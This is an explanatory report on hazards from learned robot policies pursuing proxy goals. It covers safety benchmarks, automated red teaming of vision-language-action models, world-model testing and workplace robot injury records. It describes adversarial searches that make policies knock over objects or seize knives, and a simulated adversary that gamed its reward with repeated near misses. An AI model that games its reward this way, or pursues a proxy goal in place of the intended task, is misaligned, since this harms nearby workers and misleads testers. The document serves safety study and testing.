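The search for hazards can itself learn a proxy goal. Huck (2024), in *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Human-Robot Systems*, describes a simulated worker that was rewarded for danger around a mobile robot. It learned to cause repeated near misses, because a collision would have ended the run and the reward. Rewarding only the most dangerous moment of each run almost eliminated this behavior.

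A detailed simulation has too many possible sequences to search them all, but a model simple enough to search completely may leave out the geometry that makes a cell dangerous. Huck's later method uses a simplified model to list potentially dangerous sequences, then checks them in the detailed simulation. It generally did better than the guided search alone, though neither approach can prove that a real cell is safe.

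In the bracket cell, testing with a simulated coworker would probably soon reveal that the arm doesn't stop for a hand in the tray. It would not reveal that the arm ignores a moved tray, because the search moves only the person. Adding "slide the tray 10 cm" to the worker's list of actions would be easy, and In Compliance's article already allows for actions other than body movements. The simulator would also have to produce realistic camera images, since a learned policy acts on those. Huck and colleagues suggest that the approach would suit neural networks, but they did not test one in their six cells.

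### How often successful tasks are unsafe

A policy can complete the right task and still do something dangerous. *SAFESTAGE* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. In one simulated task, the robot must move a coffee can onto a plate while a bottle stands on the can. If the arm simply moves the can, the bottle falls, but an ordinary test records a success.

The benchmark has 97 tasks, divided by when the hazard should first change what the robot does. Each task has at least one safe solution and one direct but unsafe one. With ordinary instructions, four policies (π0.5, GR00T N1.7, DreamZero and Cosmos3) had these average results:

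| When the hazard matters | Tasks | Completed | Completed safely | Share of completions that were unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before moving the object | 27 | 30.5% | 3.8% | 87% |
| During the movement | 40 | 34.8% | 17.1% | 51% |
| After the object is in place | 30 | 35.2% | 5.6% | 84% |
| All tasks | 97 | 33.7% | 9.8% | 71% |

The 71% shows that a success rate can hide most of the danger when a scene contains an unsafe shortcut. Luo and colleagues chose scenes with such shortcuts, so the figure does not estimate how often robots are unsafe in factories. The last group of tasks is particularly relevant to the bracket left hanging over the edge of a bench, because the simulation runs for five more seconds after each completed task and checks whether the object has enough support and how close it is to an edge.

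Giving the policies a general safety reminder raised the rate of safe task completion only slightly, from 9.8% to 10.1%. An instruction that named the specific hazard lowered it to 5.9%, mainly because the policies then completed fewer tasks overall.

A low violation rate can also be misleading. GR00T left the fewest hazards after placing objects, but it completed only 10.6% of all tasks, so it may rarely have reached the point of placing an object.

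*HAZARDARENA* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with pairs of scenes that require nearly the same movements, where only one scene in each pair is dangerous. For example, the robot inserts an object into a harmless slot in one scene and into a power socket in the other. If a policy can complete the safe version, poor motor skill is unlikely to explain what it does in the dangerous one.

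The evaluation also recorded whether the gripper approached the relevant object, whether it reached a point where harm was imminent, and whether it completed the task. π0, trained only on safe demonstrations, completed 36% of the safe tasks and 33% of the unsafe ones. It reached the point of imminent harm in 61% of unsafe trials, and counting only completed hazards would have missed nearly half of those.

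The results on a physical arm were similar. Across five kinds of task, with 100 trials per condition, π0 completed 46.0% of safe instructions and 39.6% of dangerous ones. In 82% of trials, it gave a dangerous object to a soft mannequin standing in for a baby. After further training on examples of refusal, it completed only 0.4% of the dangerous instructions, and its success on safe ones stayed about the same.

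Refusal training would not help in the bracket cell. In HazardArena, the policy causes harm by following a dangerous instruction, but "put the bracket in the tray" is a safe instruction. A team could still use HazardArena's paired design to compare a tray beside the fixture with one 40 cm away that is just as easy to reach. If the arm fills the tray in the first setup but descends smoothly beside the fixture in the second, the fault is in its goal.

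### Automated red teaming

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail. In *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) automated this by searching over 25 properties of a simulated scene, including object positions, camera angle, lighting and colors. The search favors scenes where the policy often fails, but it also favors variety so that it doesn't return the same problem repeatedly.

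The three policies tested succeeded in 96% to 98% of the standard tasks, yet the search found hundreds of scenes that made each of them fail. π0.5 succeeded in only 38% of trials in a held-out set of these scenes. After it was trained on its own successful attempts in the other scenes, its success rate on the held-out set rose to 82%, while its success rate on the standard tasks fell from 98.4% to 95.6%.

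Object position is one of the 25 properties, so this search looks well suited to testing the moved tray, but two of its design choices could hide a proxy goal. First, the search runs each scene four times and scores it zero if the policy fails every time, because it needs some successes to train on. A policy that always follows the fixture fails whenever the tray is far away, so the most informative scenes would score zero. Second, the method repairs any scene that contradicts the instruction. If the instruction were "put the bracket in the tray beside the fixture", the repair step would move the tray back beside the fixture. A team using the method to look for proxy goals should keep the scenes that always fail and check the repair rules for assumptions about the layout.

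The search scores only success and failure, but in the tests on a physical arm, Zhao and colleagues also plotted where the gripper ended up in each trial. The unimproved policy's failures often clustered at particular wrong places, such as an empty area to the upper right of the bowl. A tight cluster in the wrong place suggests a wrong target rather than poor aim, which would scatter the endpoints. Because the plot can reveal targets nobody had thought of beforehand, it can partly make up for an incomplete list of pairings.

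In *RedVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for dangerous events instead of failed tasks. Their method adds one hazardous or fragile object to an ordinary scene, near where the arm usually moves or grasps, and shifts it for up to ten rounds until the arm does something unsafe. Six policies acted unsafely in 64.9% to 95.5% of trials. Most of these policies were working on the task at the time, and the more capable ones generally had more unsafe trials. On physical arms, π0 and π0.5 picked up a knife or knocked over cups in more than 80% of trials.

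If the added object were a dummy hand, this method would quickly show that the bracket arm doesn't avoid hands, but it wouldn't reveal the proxy goal unless somebody also moved the tray. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) mainly tests skill instead. It made small changes to the shapes of objects and found severe failures that standard tests had missed.

### Testing in a learned world model

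Building an accurate simulator for every factory bench is expensive. A learned world model is a possible substitute. This network predicts the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's actions, so a policy can act in the video it generates.

These models can estimate overall success rates well. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared predicted and real success rates for six policies over 540 trials and found a correlation of 0.98. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88, and its predicted mix of failures broadly matched the real one.

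World models tend to err in the dangerous direction, making policies look more successful than they are. Both models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks easier than they really were. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that existing models sometimes showed a completed task after a grasp that had actually failed. Its own model reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

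To be useful in testing for a proxy goal, a world model has to predict the right kind of failure. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven world models, separating planning failures, such as going for the wrong object, from execution failures, such as dropping the right one. On one set of two-armed tasks, the predicted frequencies of these failures were off by an average of 16 to 34 percentage points, depending on the model. In one example, the real policy dropped a cloth, but the generated video showed it trying to pick up the basket. A tester relying on the video would have attributed to the policy a wrong goal it didn't have.

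The opposite error, underestimating a drop in success, is worse. When the researchers changed a scene in a way that sharply lowered real success, 95.2% of the models' responses understated the drop. Moving the tray is such a change. The bracket cell's own recordings also never show the tray away from the fixture, so a world model trained on them might generate a video of the bracket landing where it should. World models could help a team choose among thousands of candidate scenes, but the team should still move the real tray, which takes a few seconds.

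### Looking for the cue inside the network

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network is doing from its internal activity. If they could show which part of the image determines the arm's destination, a team might not need to guess which pairings to test.

Some evidence suggests that a policy's internal activity can help predict unsafe behavior. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues built a guard that uses the internal activity of π0 to estimate whether something unsafe is about to happen. With at most 10% false alarms, it detected 73% of unsafe runs on familiar tasks and 69% on new ones. Letting it stop the robot reduced unsafe runs from 91% to 31% on familiar tasks and from 98% to 47% on new ones, but also lowered ordinary success by 4 and 10 percentage points, respectively.

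The guard learned from labeled examples of unsafe runs, and it gives a risk score without a reason. It could learn to detect a pattern in the network's activity that precedes collisions without showing that the arm is following a clamp.

Finding information inside a network also doesn't show that the policy uses it, as π0.5's trouble with the moved wine bottle illustrates. A team that found the tray's true position in the bracket policy's activity could easily conclude, wrongly, that the policy was using it.

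Blocking one route through π0.5 at a time was more informative because it showed which route was moving the arm. This is probably the best evidence so far that interpretability can reveal the cue a robot policy follows. The test required full access to the network, so a factory that buys a closed policy can't repeat it. The researchers also already suspected that the object's old position mattered.

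For now, interpretability seems more useful for suggesting tests than for replacing them. A team could cover the tray in recorded images, then the clamp, and compare how much each change shifts the arm's planned destination. If covering the clamp shifts it more, the team has a good reason to move the real clamp in the next test. Covering other parts of the image in turn might also draw attention to something nobody had planned to test, such as a shadow.

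## What injury records and reported incidents show

Injury records might reveal whether a robot arm pursuing a proxy goal has already hurt somebody, and designers following ISO 12100 consult accident history when they estimate risk. Researchers in several countries have counted robot injuries, and news organizations have covered a few accidents in detail. None of these public records establishes a proxy goal as the cause of an injury. How much reassurance this gives depends on which robots the records cover and what people write down after an accident.

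### Robot injuries in the United States

US death records have had no separate code for robots. Layne (2023), a researcher at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), therefore searched the written descriptions in a national census of work-related deaths for terms such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless", then read each match to confirm that a robot was involved. Layne reported 41 deaths in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*.

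Thirty-four of the robots were stationary and 7 were mobile. According to the descriptions, 32 cases involved a robot that touched the person while moving under its own power. In 24 cases, someone was maintaining the robot. Where the type of maintenance was recorded, it was usually a small job, such as clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. Most of the machines appeared to be traditional industrial robots.

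Layne believes that the search missed some deaths. An earlier NIOSH count, quoted in Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways*, found 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015, a higher number over a shorter period. The two counts presumably used different definitions of a robot. The date of the first US death is also uncertain. CDC (1985) described a death at a die-casting machine as the first documented case, but Layne dates the first to 1979, when a robot arm that retrieved parts in a car plant struck a worker and kept running for 30 minutes before anyone found him.

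In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) studied injuries that people mostly survived. They found 77 robot accidents between 2015 and 2022 in the severe injury reports that employers send to the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Stationary robots caused 54 of these accidents, with 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, with 27 injuries, mainly broken legs and feet. Sanders and colleagues recommend collision avoidance systems that can detect a single hand or foot, which the coworker in the bracket cell would have needed.

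An employer has to file one of these reports only if a worker is admitted to hospital, has an amputation or loses an eye. A bracket that crushes two fingers without severing them might lead to an emergency room visit and no report. The federal data also leave out states that run their own safety programs, including Michigan, which had the most deaths in Layne's count along with Ohio, at six each.

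Workers' compensation claims include less severe injuries. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, searched the state's claims by keyword, had three people review each of the 2,399 matches and kept 1,076 as robot-related. About 85% of these required only medical treatment or at most a week off work, and cuts and bruises were the most common injuries. Ohio averaged about 54 robot-related claims a year, while the severe injury reports contain about 10 robot accidents a year for a much larger part of the country.

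Many of the Ohio claims had little to do with how a robot moved. Overexertion, such as lifting parts, accounted for 222, and slips, trips and falls for another 114. The robot had no power in at least 202 claims. The annual number of claims fell by about half over the two decades, but Suresh and colleagues couldn't calculate injury rates because they lacked reliable employee counts.

### Korea and Germany

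Lee, Shin and Lim (2021), in *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, collected records of 369 accidents that injured robot operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019. In 52% of the accidents, the machine caught or crushed part of the operator's body, and in 36% it collided with the operator. Hands and fingers were the most common injury site (31%), but injuries to the head or face (24%) and the neck, shoulders or chest (22%) were also common.

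German figures come from BGHM, which insures employers in the wood and metal industries against workplace accidents. Umbreit (2017) sorted 51 severe accidents at industrial robot installations by cause. Technical causes, such as a missing interlock switch, accounted for 37%. Another 22% involved tampering with safeguards, and 39% involved misbehavior without tampering, such as climbing over a barrier.

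| Records | Period | Cases | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| US deaths (Layne) | 1992–2017 | 41 | Stationary robot hits or crushes someone, often during maintenance |
| US severe injury reports (Sanders and colleagues) | 2015–2022 | 77 | Finger amputation or fracture |
| Ohio compensation claims (Suresh and colleagues) | 2001–2020 | 1,076 | Cut or bruise from contact with equipment |
| Korean operator injuries (Lee and colleagues) | 2009–2019 | 369 | Machine catches or crushes a body part |
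| German severe accidents (Umbreit) | 2009–2016 | 51 | Person gets past a missing, disabled or ignored safeguard |

All five datasets end by 2022, and Google DeepMind introduced the term "vision-language-action model" in 2023, so these tables could not include such a policy even if reporting had been perfect. Official sources have been slow to add newer data. NIOSH's *Robotics in the Workplace* (2024), updated in October 2026, still cites Layne's count, which ends in 2017.

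### Are any of these collaborative robots?

Suresh and colleagues classified 815 of the 1,076 Ohio claims (75.7%) as "collaborative", but this is not a count of claims involving arms designed to work without a fence. They also used the category for applications such as assembly, material handling and welding, and the data start in 2001, several years before arms of that kind were on the market.

The "collaborative" category seems broad, since the researchers could confirm that the robot was uncaged in only 336 claims. At least 479 of the "collaborative" claims must therefore have involved a caged robot or had a description too vague to tell. Caging was unclear in 54.8% of all claims, probably because each description was only one to three sentences long.

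The Korean and German data don't separate collaborative robots from other robots. Many of the German accidents involved a worker climbing over a barrier or disabling a door switch, which can't happen in a cell that has neither. Because collaborative applications remove some of the usual causes, these percentages are a poor guide to what will go wrong in them.

Temporary employment agencies accounted for 114 of the Ohio claims, and 98 of those involved people working in manufacturing. Suresh and colleagues point out that temporary workers often don't know the workplace and may have had too little safety training. This explanation concerns what the worker knew about the robot, but nobody recorded whether a robot behaved differently because an unfamiliar person was there.

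### What people were doing

The studies' findings seem to conflict on when accidents happen. At least 58.5% of the US deaths and 43% of the Korean accidents involved maintenance. But Umbreit (2019) reports in *Mensch-Roboter-Kollaboration* that only 10% of 52 severe German accidents happened during maintenance or cleaning, while 77% happened during production or a disruption to it.

Much of this disagreement probably comes from how the studies classify clearing a jam. Layne counted it as maintenance. Lee and colleagues counted removing foreign material from a running machine as abnormal operation. Umbreit's production category explicitly includes disruptions. A worker who reaches in to free a stuck part could therefore appear under a different heading in each country.

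Robot accidents commonly involve a person who is close to the robot when its designers expected nobody to be there, or expected the robot to be still. *Identifying human-robot interaction (HRI) incident archetypes* (2025) supports this. It groups 303 accident reports into seven types, with unexpected activation accounting for more than 60% of the reports. Sensor and signal errors became more frequent in the later reports.

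This matters for the bracket cell because its bench is unfenced. The coworker is always within reach of the arm, which is nearly always powered, so a situation that would be exceptional in a fenced cell is normal here.

### How the forms would classify the bracket accident

Suppose the invented accident had really happened and somebody entered it into each of these systems.

| Classification | Most likely entry |
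|---|---|
| US injury codes | Caught in running equipment |
| Korean direct causes | Unsafe behavior: access to a dangerous place |
| German causes | Misbehavior without tampering, or a technical cause |
| Seven incident types | Perhaps "faulty commands" or "blind automation danger" |

Most of these entries would be defensible, but none would mention the tray or the fixture. The Korean entry would also be misleading. Lee and colleagues assigned 237 of the 369 accidents to unsafe behavior, including 148 to "access to dangerous places or parts". A hand resting on the bench fits that description well, although the spot was dangerous only because the policy sent the arm there.

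Classifying causes this way can also lead investigators to focus the remedy on the worker. Lee and colleagues traced most accidents to personal factors such as stress, haste and physical capability, and concluded that risk assessments should cover them. Haste does matter, but an investigator who starts from a list of human shortcomings will probably find one. The coworker would then get more training, and nobody would change where the arm delivers.

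They also reviewed risk assessments from three Korean electronics manufacturers. One assessment covered a robot that assembled smartphone camera modules less than 2 meters from an operator, with no barrier between them. The assessment listed 27 hazards, of which 21 were mechanical, four electrical and two ergonomic. These categories, like other hazard checklists, don't prompt a team to ask where the robot might go.

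### A death during a test cycle

*Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, The Machine Record's summary of OSHA's account, describes an accident on March 29, 2018, that killed a 63-year-old US worker. The worker entered a robot cell to adjust a sensor, then asked the operator to restart the equipment to check that the problem was fixed. Three robots completed two cycles without incident. During the third, the worker stepped into the area of one robot, which came down on the worker's head and pushed it onto a jig, a device that holds parts in position. A probe on the jig pierced the skull.

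The sensor had needed adjusting, but OSHA does not mention a failure during the fatal cycle in its account. The robot had made the same movement twice while the worker watched. This suggests that the robot was performing its task competently while the worker was in its path.

A similar accident happened in Japan in June 2025. According to *死亡災害発生状況(1月把握分)* (2026), from the Shizuoka Labor Bureau (静岡労働局), an agency worker on a welding line leaned in between a transfer robot and a welding jig to check on the equipment. The robot trapped the worker against the jig, and the worker died in January 2026. The entry gives the time of day, industry, workplace size, type of accident and a short description, but no information about how the robot was controlled.

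In both accidents, a fixed object made the contact far worse, as the bench does in the bracket cell. In the die-casting death that CDC investigated in the 1980s, a fixed pole created a pinch point behind the robot, and neither the operator nor the other workers seemed to have recognized the danger.

### The chess robot

In July 2022, a chess-playing robot arm broke a seven-year-old boy's finger at a tournament in Moscow. Video shows the arm taking a piece from the board. The boy then reached in to make his move, and the gripper closed on his finger and held it until adults freed him. According to The Guardian, Russian chess officials said he should have waited for the robot to finish.

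If so, the robot's designers had relied on players to wait their turn. The officials also said the robot had played many earlier games without trouble. Those games are weak evidence of safety if nearly all the opponents waited, just as the bracket policy's demonstrations contain no information about hands because every worker kept theirs back.

No public account establishes that the chess robot's arm had learned its movements. Skill at chess does not ensure that a robot can respond usefully to a hand on the board, and a simple program that closes the gripper at a given square would injure a finger there just as easily as a learned policy would.

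### The robot that supposedly took a man for a box

The accident that sounds most like the result of a proxy goal happened in November 2023 at a vegetable-packing plant in Goseong, South Korea. A robot that moved boxes onto pallets seized a man and pressed him against a conveyor belt, and he died of head and chest injuries. He worked for a company that installed such robots and had come to inspect this one. Trouble with the robot's sensor had postponed a test run.

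South Korea's Yonhap news agency reported that the robot had apparently failed to distinguish the man from a box. International outlets repeated this description, often in their headlines. It suggests that the robot detected the man but misclassified him.

Police gave the Associated Press a different account. An investigator said the machine did not use advanced artificial intelligence and simply picked up boxes and put them on pallets. Another officer said security footage showed the man approaching with a box in his hands, which had probably triggered the robot. That officer rejected the idea that the robot had confused him with a box.

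The difference matters for finding the cause. If the robot used a trained image classifier, investigators would want to know what data it was trained on. If a sensor only detected that something had arrived, it may have worked correctly, because a box was there. The design would then have treated "something is at the pickup point" as if it meant "a box is there and nobody is near it". That resembles a proxy, but an engineer could read it in the program, as with the rental cars' anti-theft rule.

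Police made these statements while investigators were still checking for technical defects and safety failings. The statements show that the box story had not been established, but they don't show whether the sensor was faulty.

### Humanoid near misses

Humanoid robots are more likely to use learned controllers, at least for balance. In a video from 2025, a Unitree H1 humanoid hanging from a tether thrashed its arms and legs while people nearby scrambled away. Its operators, from the robot-fighting startup REK, later blamed a whole-body policy they had started while the robot's feet were off the ground.

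If the operators are right, this is a good example of distribution shift. A policy trained only with the robot's feet on a floor may make ever larger corrections when the robot hangs in the air. It is a poor example of goal misgeneralization, because the robot flailed instead of competently pursuing a different goal. The explanation comes from the operators, not from an independent investigation.

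A former head of product safety at the humanoid maker Figure AI sued the company in November 2025, CNBC reported. He alleged that he lost his job after warning that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that one had malfunctioned and cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure denied his claims and said it dismissed him for poor performance. The robot's task at the time isn't public, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a motor failed or the policy directed the robot to the wrong target.

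### Sorting the cases

The table adds one more death from Layne's study, in which a driverless forklift restarted and crushed a worker who was removing debris from it.

| Case | Did a part fail? | Did the robot carry on competently? | Was the person or layout outside the plan? | Was the controller learned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US die-casting cell, 1980s | None reported | Apparently | Yes, worker inside the cell | Almost certainly not |
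| US test cycle, 2018 | None reported in the fatal cycle | Apparently | Yes, worker inside the cell | Not stated |
| US driverless forklift | Not stated | Unclear, it restarted | Yes, worker clearing debris | Not stated |
| Moscow chess robot, 2022 | None established | Partly, but it gripped a finger | Yes, according to officials | Not established |
| Goseong packing plant, 2023 | Earlier sensor trouble, role unclear | Apparently | Yes, man beside the robot | Apparently not, according to police |
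| Shizuoka welding line, 2025 | None reported | Apparently | Yes, worker between robot and jig | Not stated |
| Unitree H1 on a tether, 2025 | None reported | No | Yes, feet off the ground | Apparently |
| Figure refrigerator (alleged) | Alleged malfunction | Unknown | Unknown | Not established |

Most of these robots seem to have injured someone without any part failing, by continuing an ordinary movement while a person was in an unplanned location. This is solid evidence for the half of the bracket scenario in which competent motion toward an occupied spot maims or kills someone, which can happen even without a broken component or a learned policy.

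No case in the table involves a controller known to be learned that skillfully pursued the wrong goal. The Unitree incident is the closest to a case with a learned controller at fault, but the robot's behavior was no longer skillful when it failed.

A lack of reported cases also doesn't show that there were none. An accident summary of a few sentences may omit a worn brake or a faulty sensor, and some investigations never publish their findings.

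### Rare, or impossible to see?

One possible explanation for the absence of a confirmed case is that robots pursuing proxy goals seldom hurt anyone, even though policies readily pursue such goals in laboratory tests. Most wrong deliveries land on an empty bench, contact limits reduce the harm from many of the rest, and workers may learn to avoid an arm that behaves oddly.

The other possible explanation is that the records couldn't reveal an injury caused by a policy whose objective didn't transfer. Few learned policies have controlled robots near people for long, and injury forms have no field for the type of controller or its training data. If a robot misplaces brackets but hurts nobody, the error doesn't enter injury statistics.

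A rough calculation shows how little the absence can tell us under these conditions. Suppose that learned policies run for $E$ hours near people and cause $\lambda$ proxy-goal injuries per hour, and that a fraction $r$ of the resulting reports contain enough to identify the cause. The constant-rate formula for failure-free test hours then gives the chance of no identified case:

$$P(\text{none}) = e^{-E\lambda r}$$

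If 1,000 robot arms each work 2,000 hours a year, they work 2 million hours a year in total. These numbers and the injury rates below are invented.

| Share of reports that identify the cause | Chance of no identified case at 1 injury per million hours | Chance at 1 injury per 10 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 90% | 99% |
| 100% | 14% | 82% |

If 5% of reports identify the cause, a year without an identified case is almost equally likely at either injury rate, so it barely helps distinguish between them. If every report identified the cause, such a year would be fairly strong evidence for the lower rate.

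Injury records currently identify probably close to none of the injuries caused by proxy goals, so poor visibility is the better-supported explanation for the lack of recorded cases. The true number could still easily be zero, because so few learned policies run in shared workspaces. As ISO 12100 already warns, an integrator should not use "no accidents on record" to justify a low probability estimate.

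### What a useful report would contain

Investigators can't work out what a policy was following from the injury alone. For the bracket cell, they would need at least the following.

| Information | What it would help establish |
|---|---|
| Exact version of the policy | Which network to rerun, since a retrained one may behave differently |
| Layouts used in training | Whether the tray and the fixture ever stood apart |
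| Instruction at the time | Whether somebody had asked for a different delivery |
| Video, camera input and motion log | Where the tray and hand were, and whether the arm moved steadily or fumbled |
| Recent changes | Whether anyone had moved the tray, retrained the policy or assigned a new coworker |

Together these would narrow the cause considerably. For example, a frozen camera image would suggest a hardware fault, while a steady path to the tray's old place would suggest that the policy had learned a proxy objective. To confirm the cause, investigators would have to rebuild the bench and run tests that distinguish between the possible explanations on the same version of the policy. They could do this only if someone had kept the old network after updating it.

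Current rules require employers to report very little about how a robot's policy was trained. An employer reporting a severe injury to OSHA has to give the time and place, the number and names of the injured workers, a contact person and a brief description. The employer may also have bought the policy already trained and never seen the demonstrations used to train it. Suresh and colleagues suggest adding the robot's model number, and Sanders and colleagues want more structured descriptions. NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types* adds that a standard classification for robot injuries would help investigators find cases, which they currently look for by keyword. All three changes would improve the statistics, but a model number doesn't identify the policy, and two arms of the same model can run policies with different goals.

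From January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation will go a little further by requiring records of which versions of safety software were uploaded to a machine. Some machines must also log the decisions of software that performs safety functions. The bracket policy performs no safety function, so investigators could have a full history of the speed monitor but no record of the network that chose where to put the bracket.

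US rules for automated vehicles are much closer to what is needed. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system or an advanced driver assistance system was active within 30 seconds of the impact. Under the version in force from June 2025, they have five days to report the most serious crashes. The form includes the version of the driving system, the vehicle's movement before the crash, the road and weather conditions, and whether video or other data exist. It also has a field for whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain, the conditions its developer designed it for.

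The companies required to report vehicle crashes know the software involved, while an employer with a robot arm often does not. But the vehicle data also have gaps. Companies can ask the agency to keep the system version, design domain and crash description confidential, and the form has no field for what the system was trained on. The reports also don't include total miles driven, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from them alone.

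A robot version would need a more specific question than the one about the design domain. The team in the bracket cell believed that the policy could find the tray anywhere on the bench, so it would have answered that the arm was operating within its intended conditions. A field for anything that had moved since the training data were collected would be harder to get wrong, and the team would have recorded there that the tray had moved by 40 cm.
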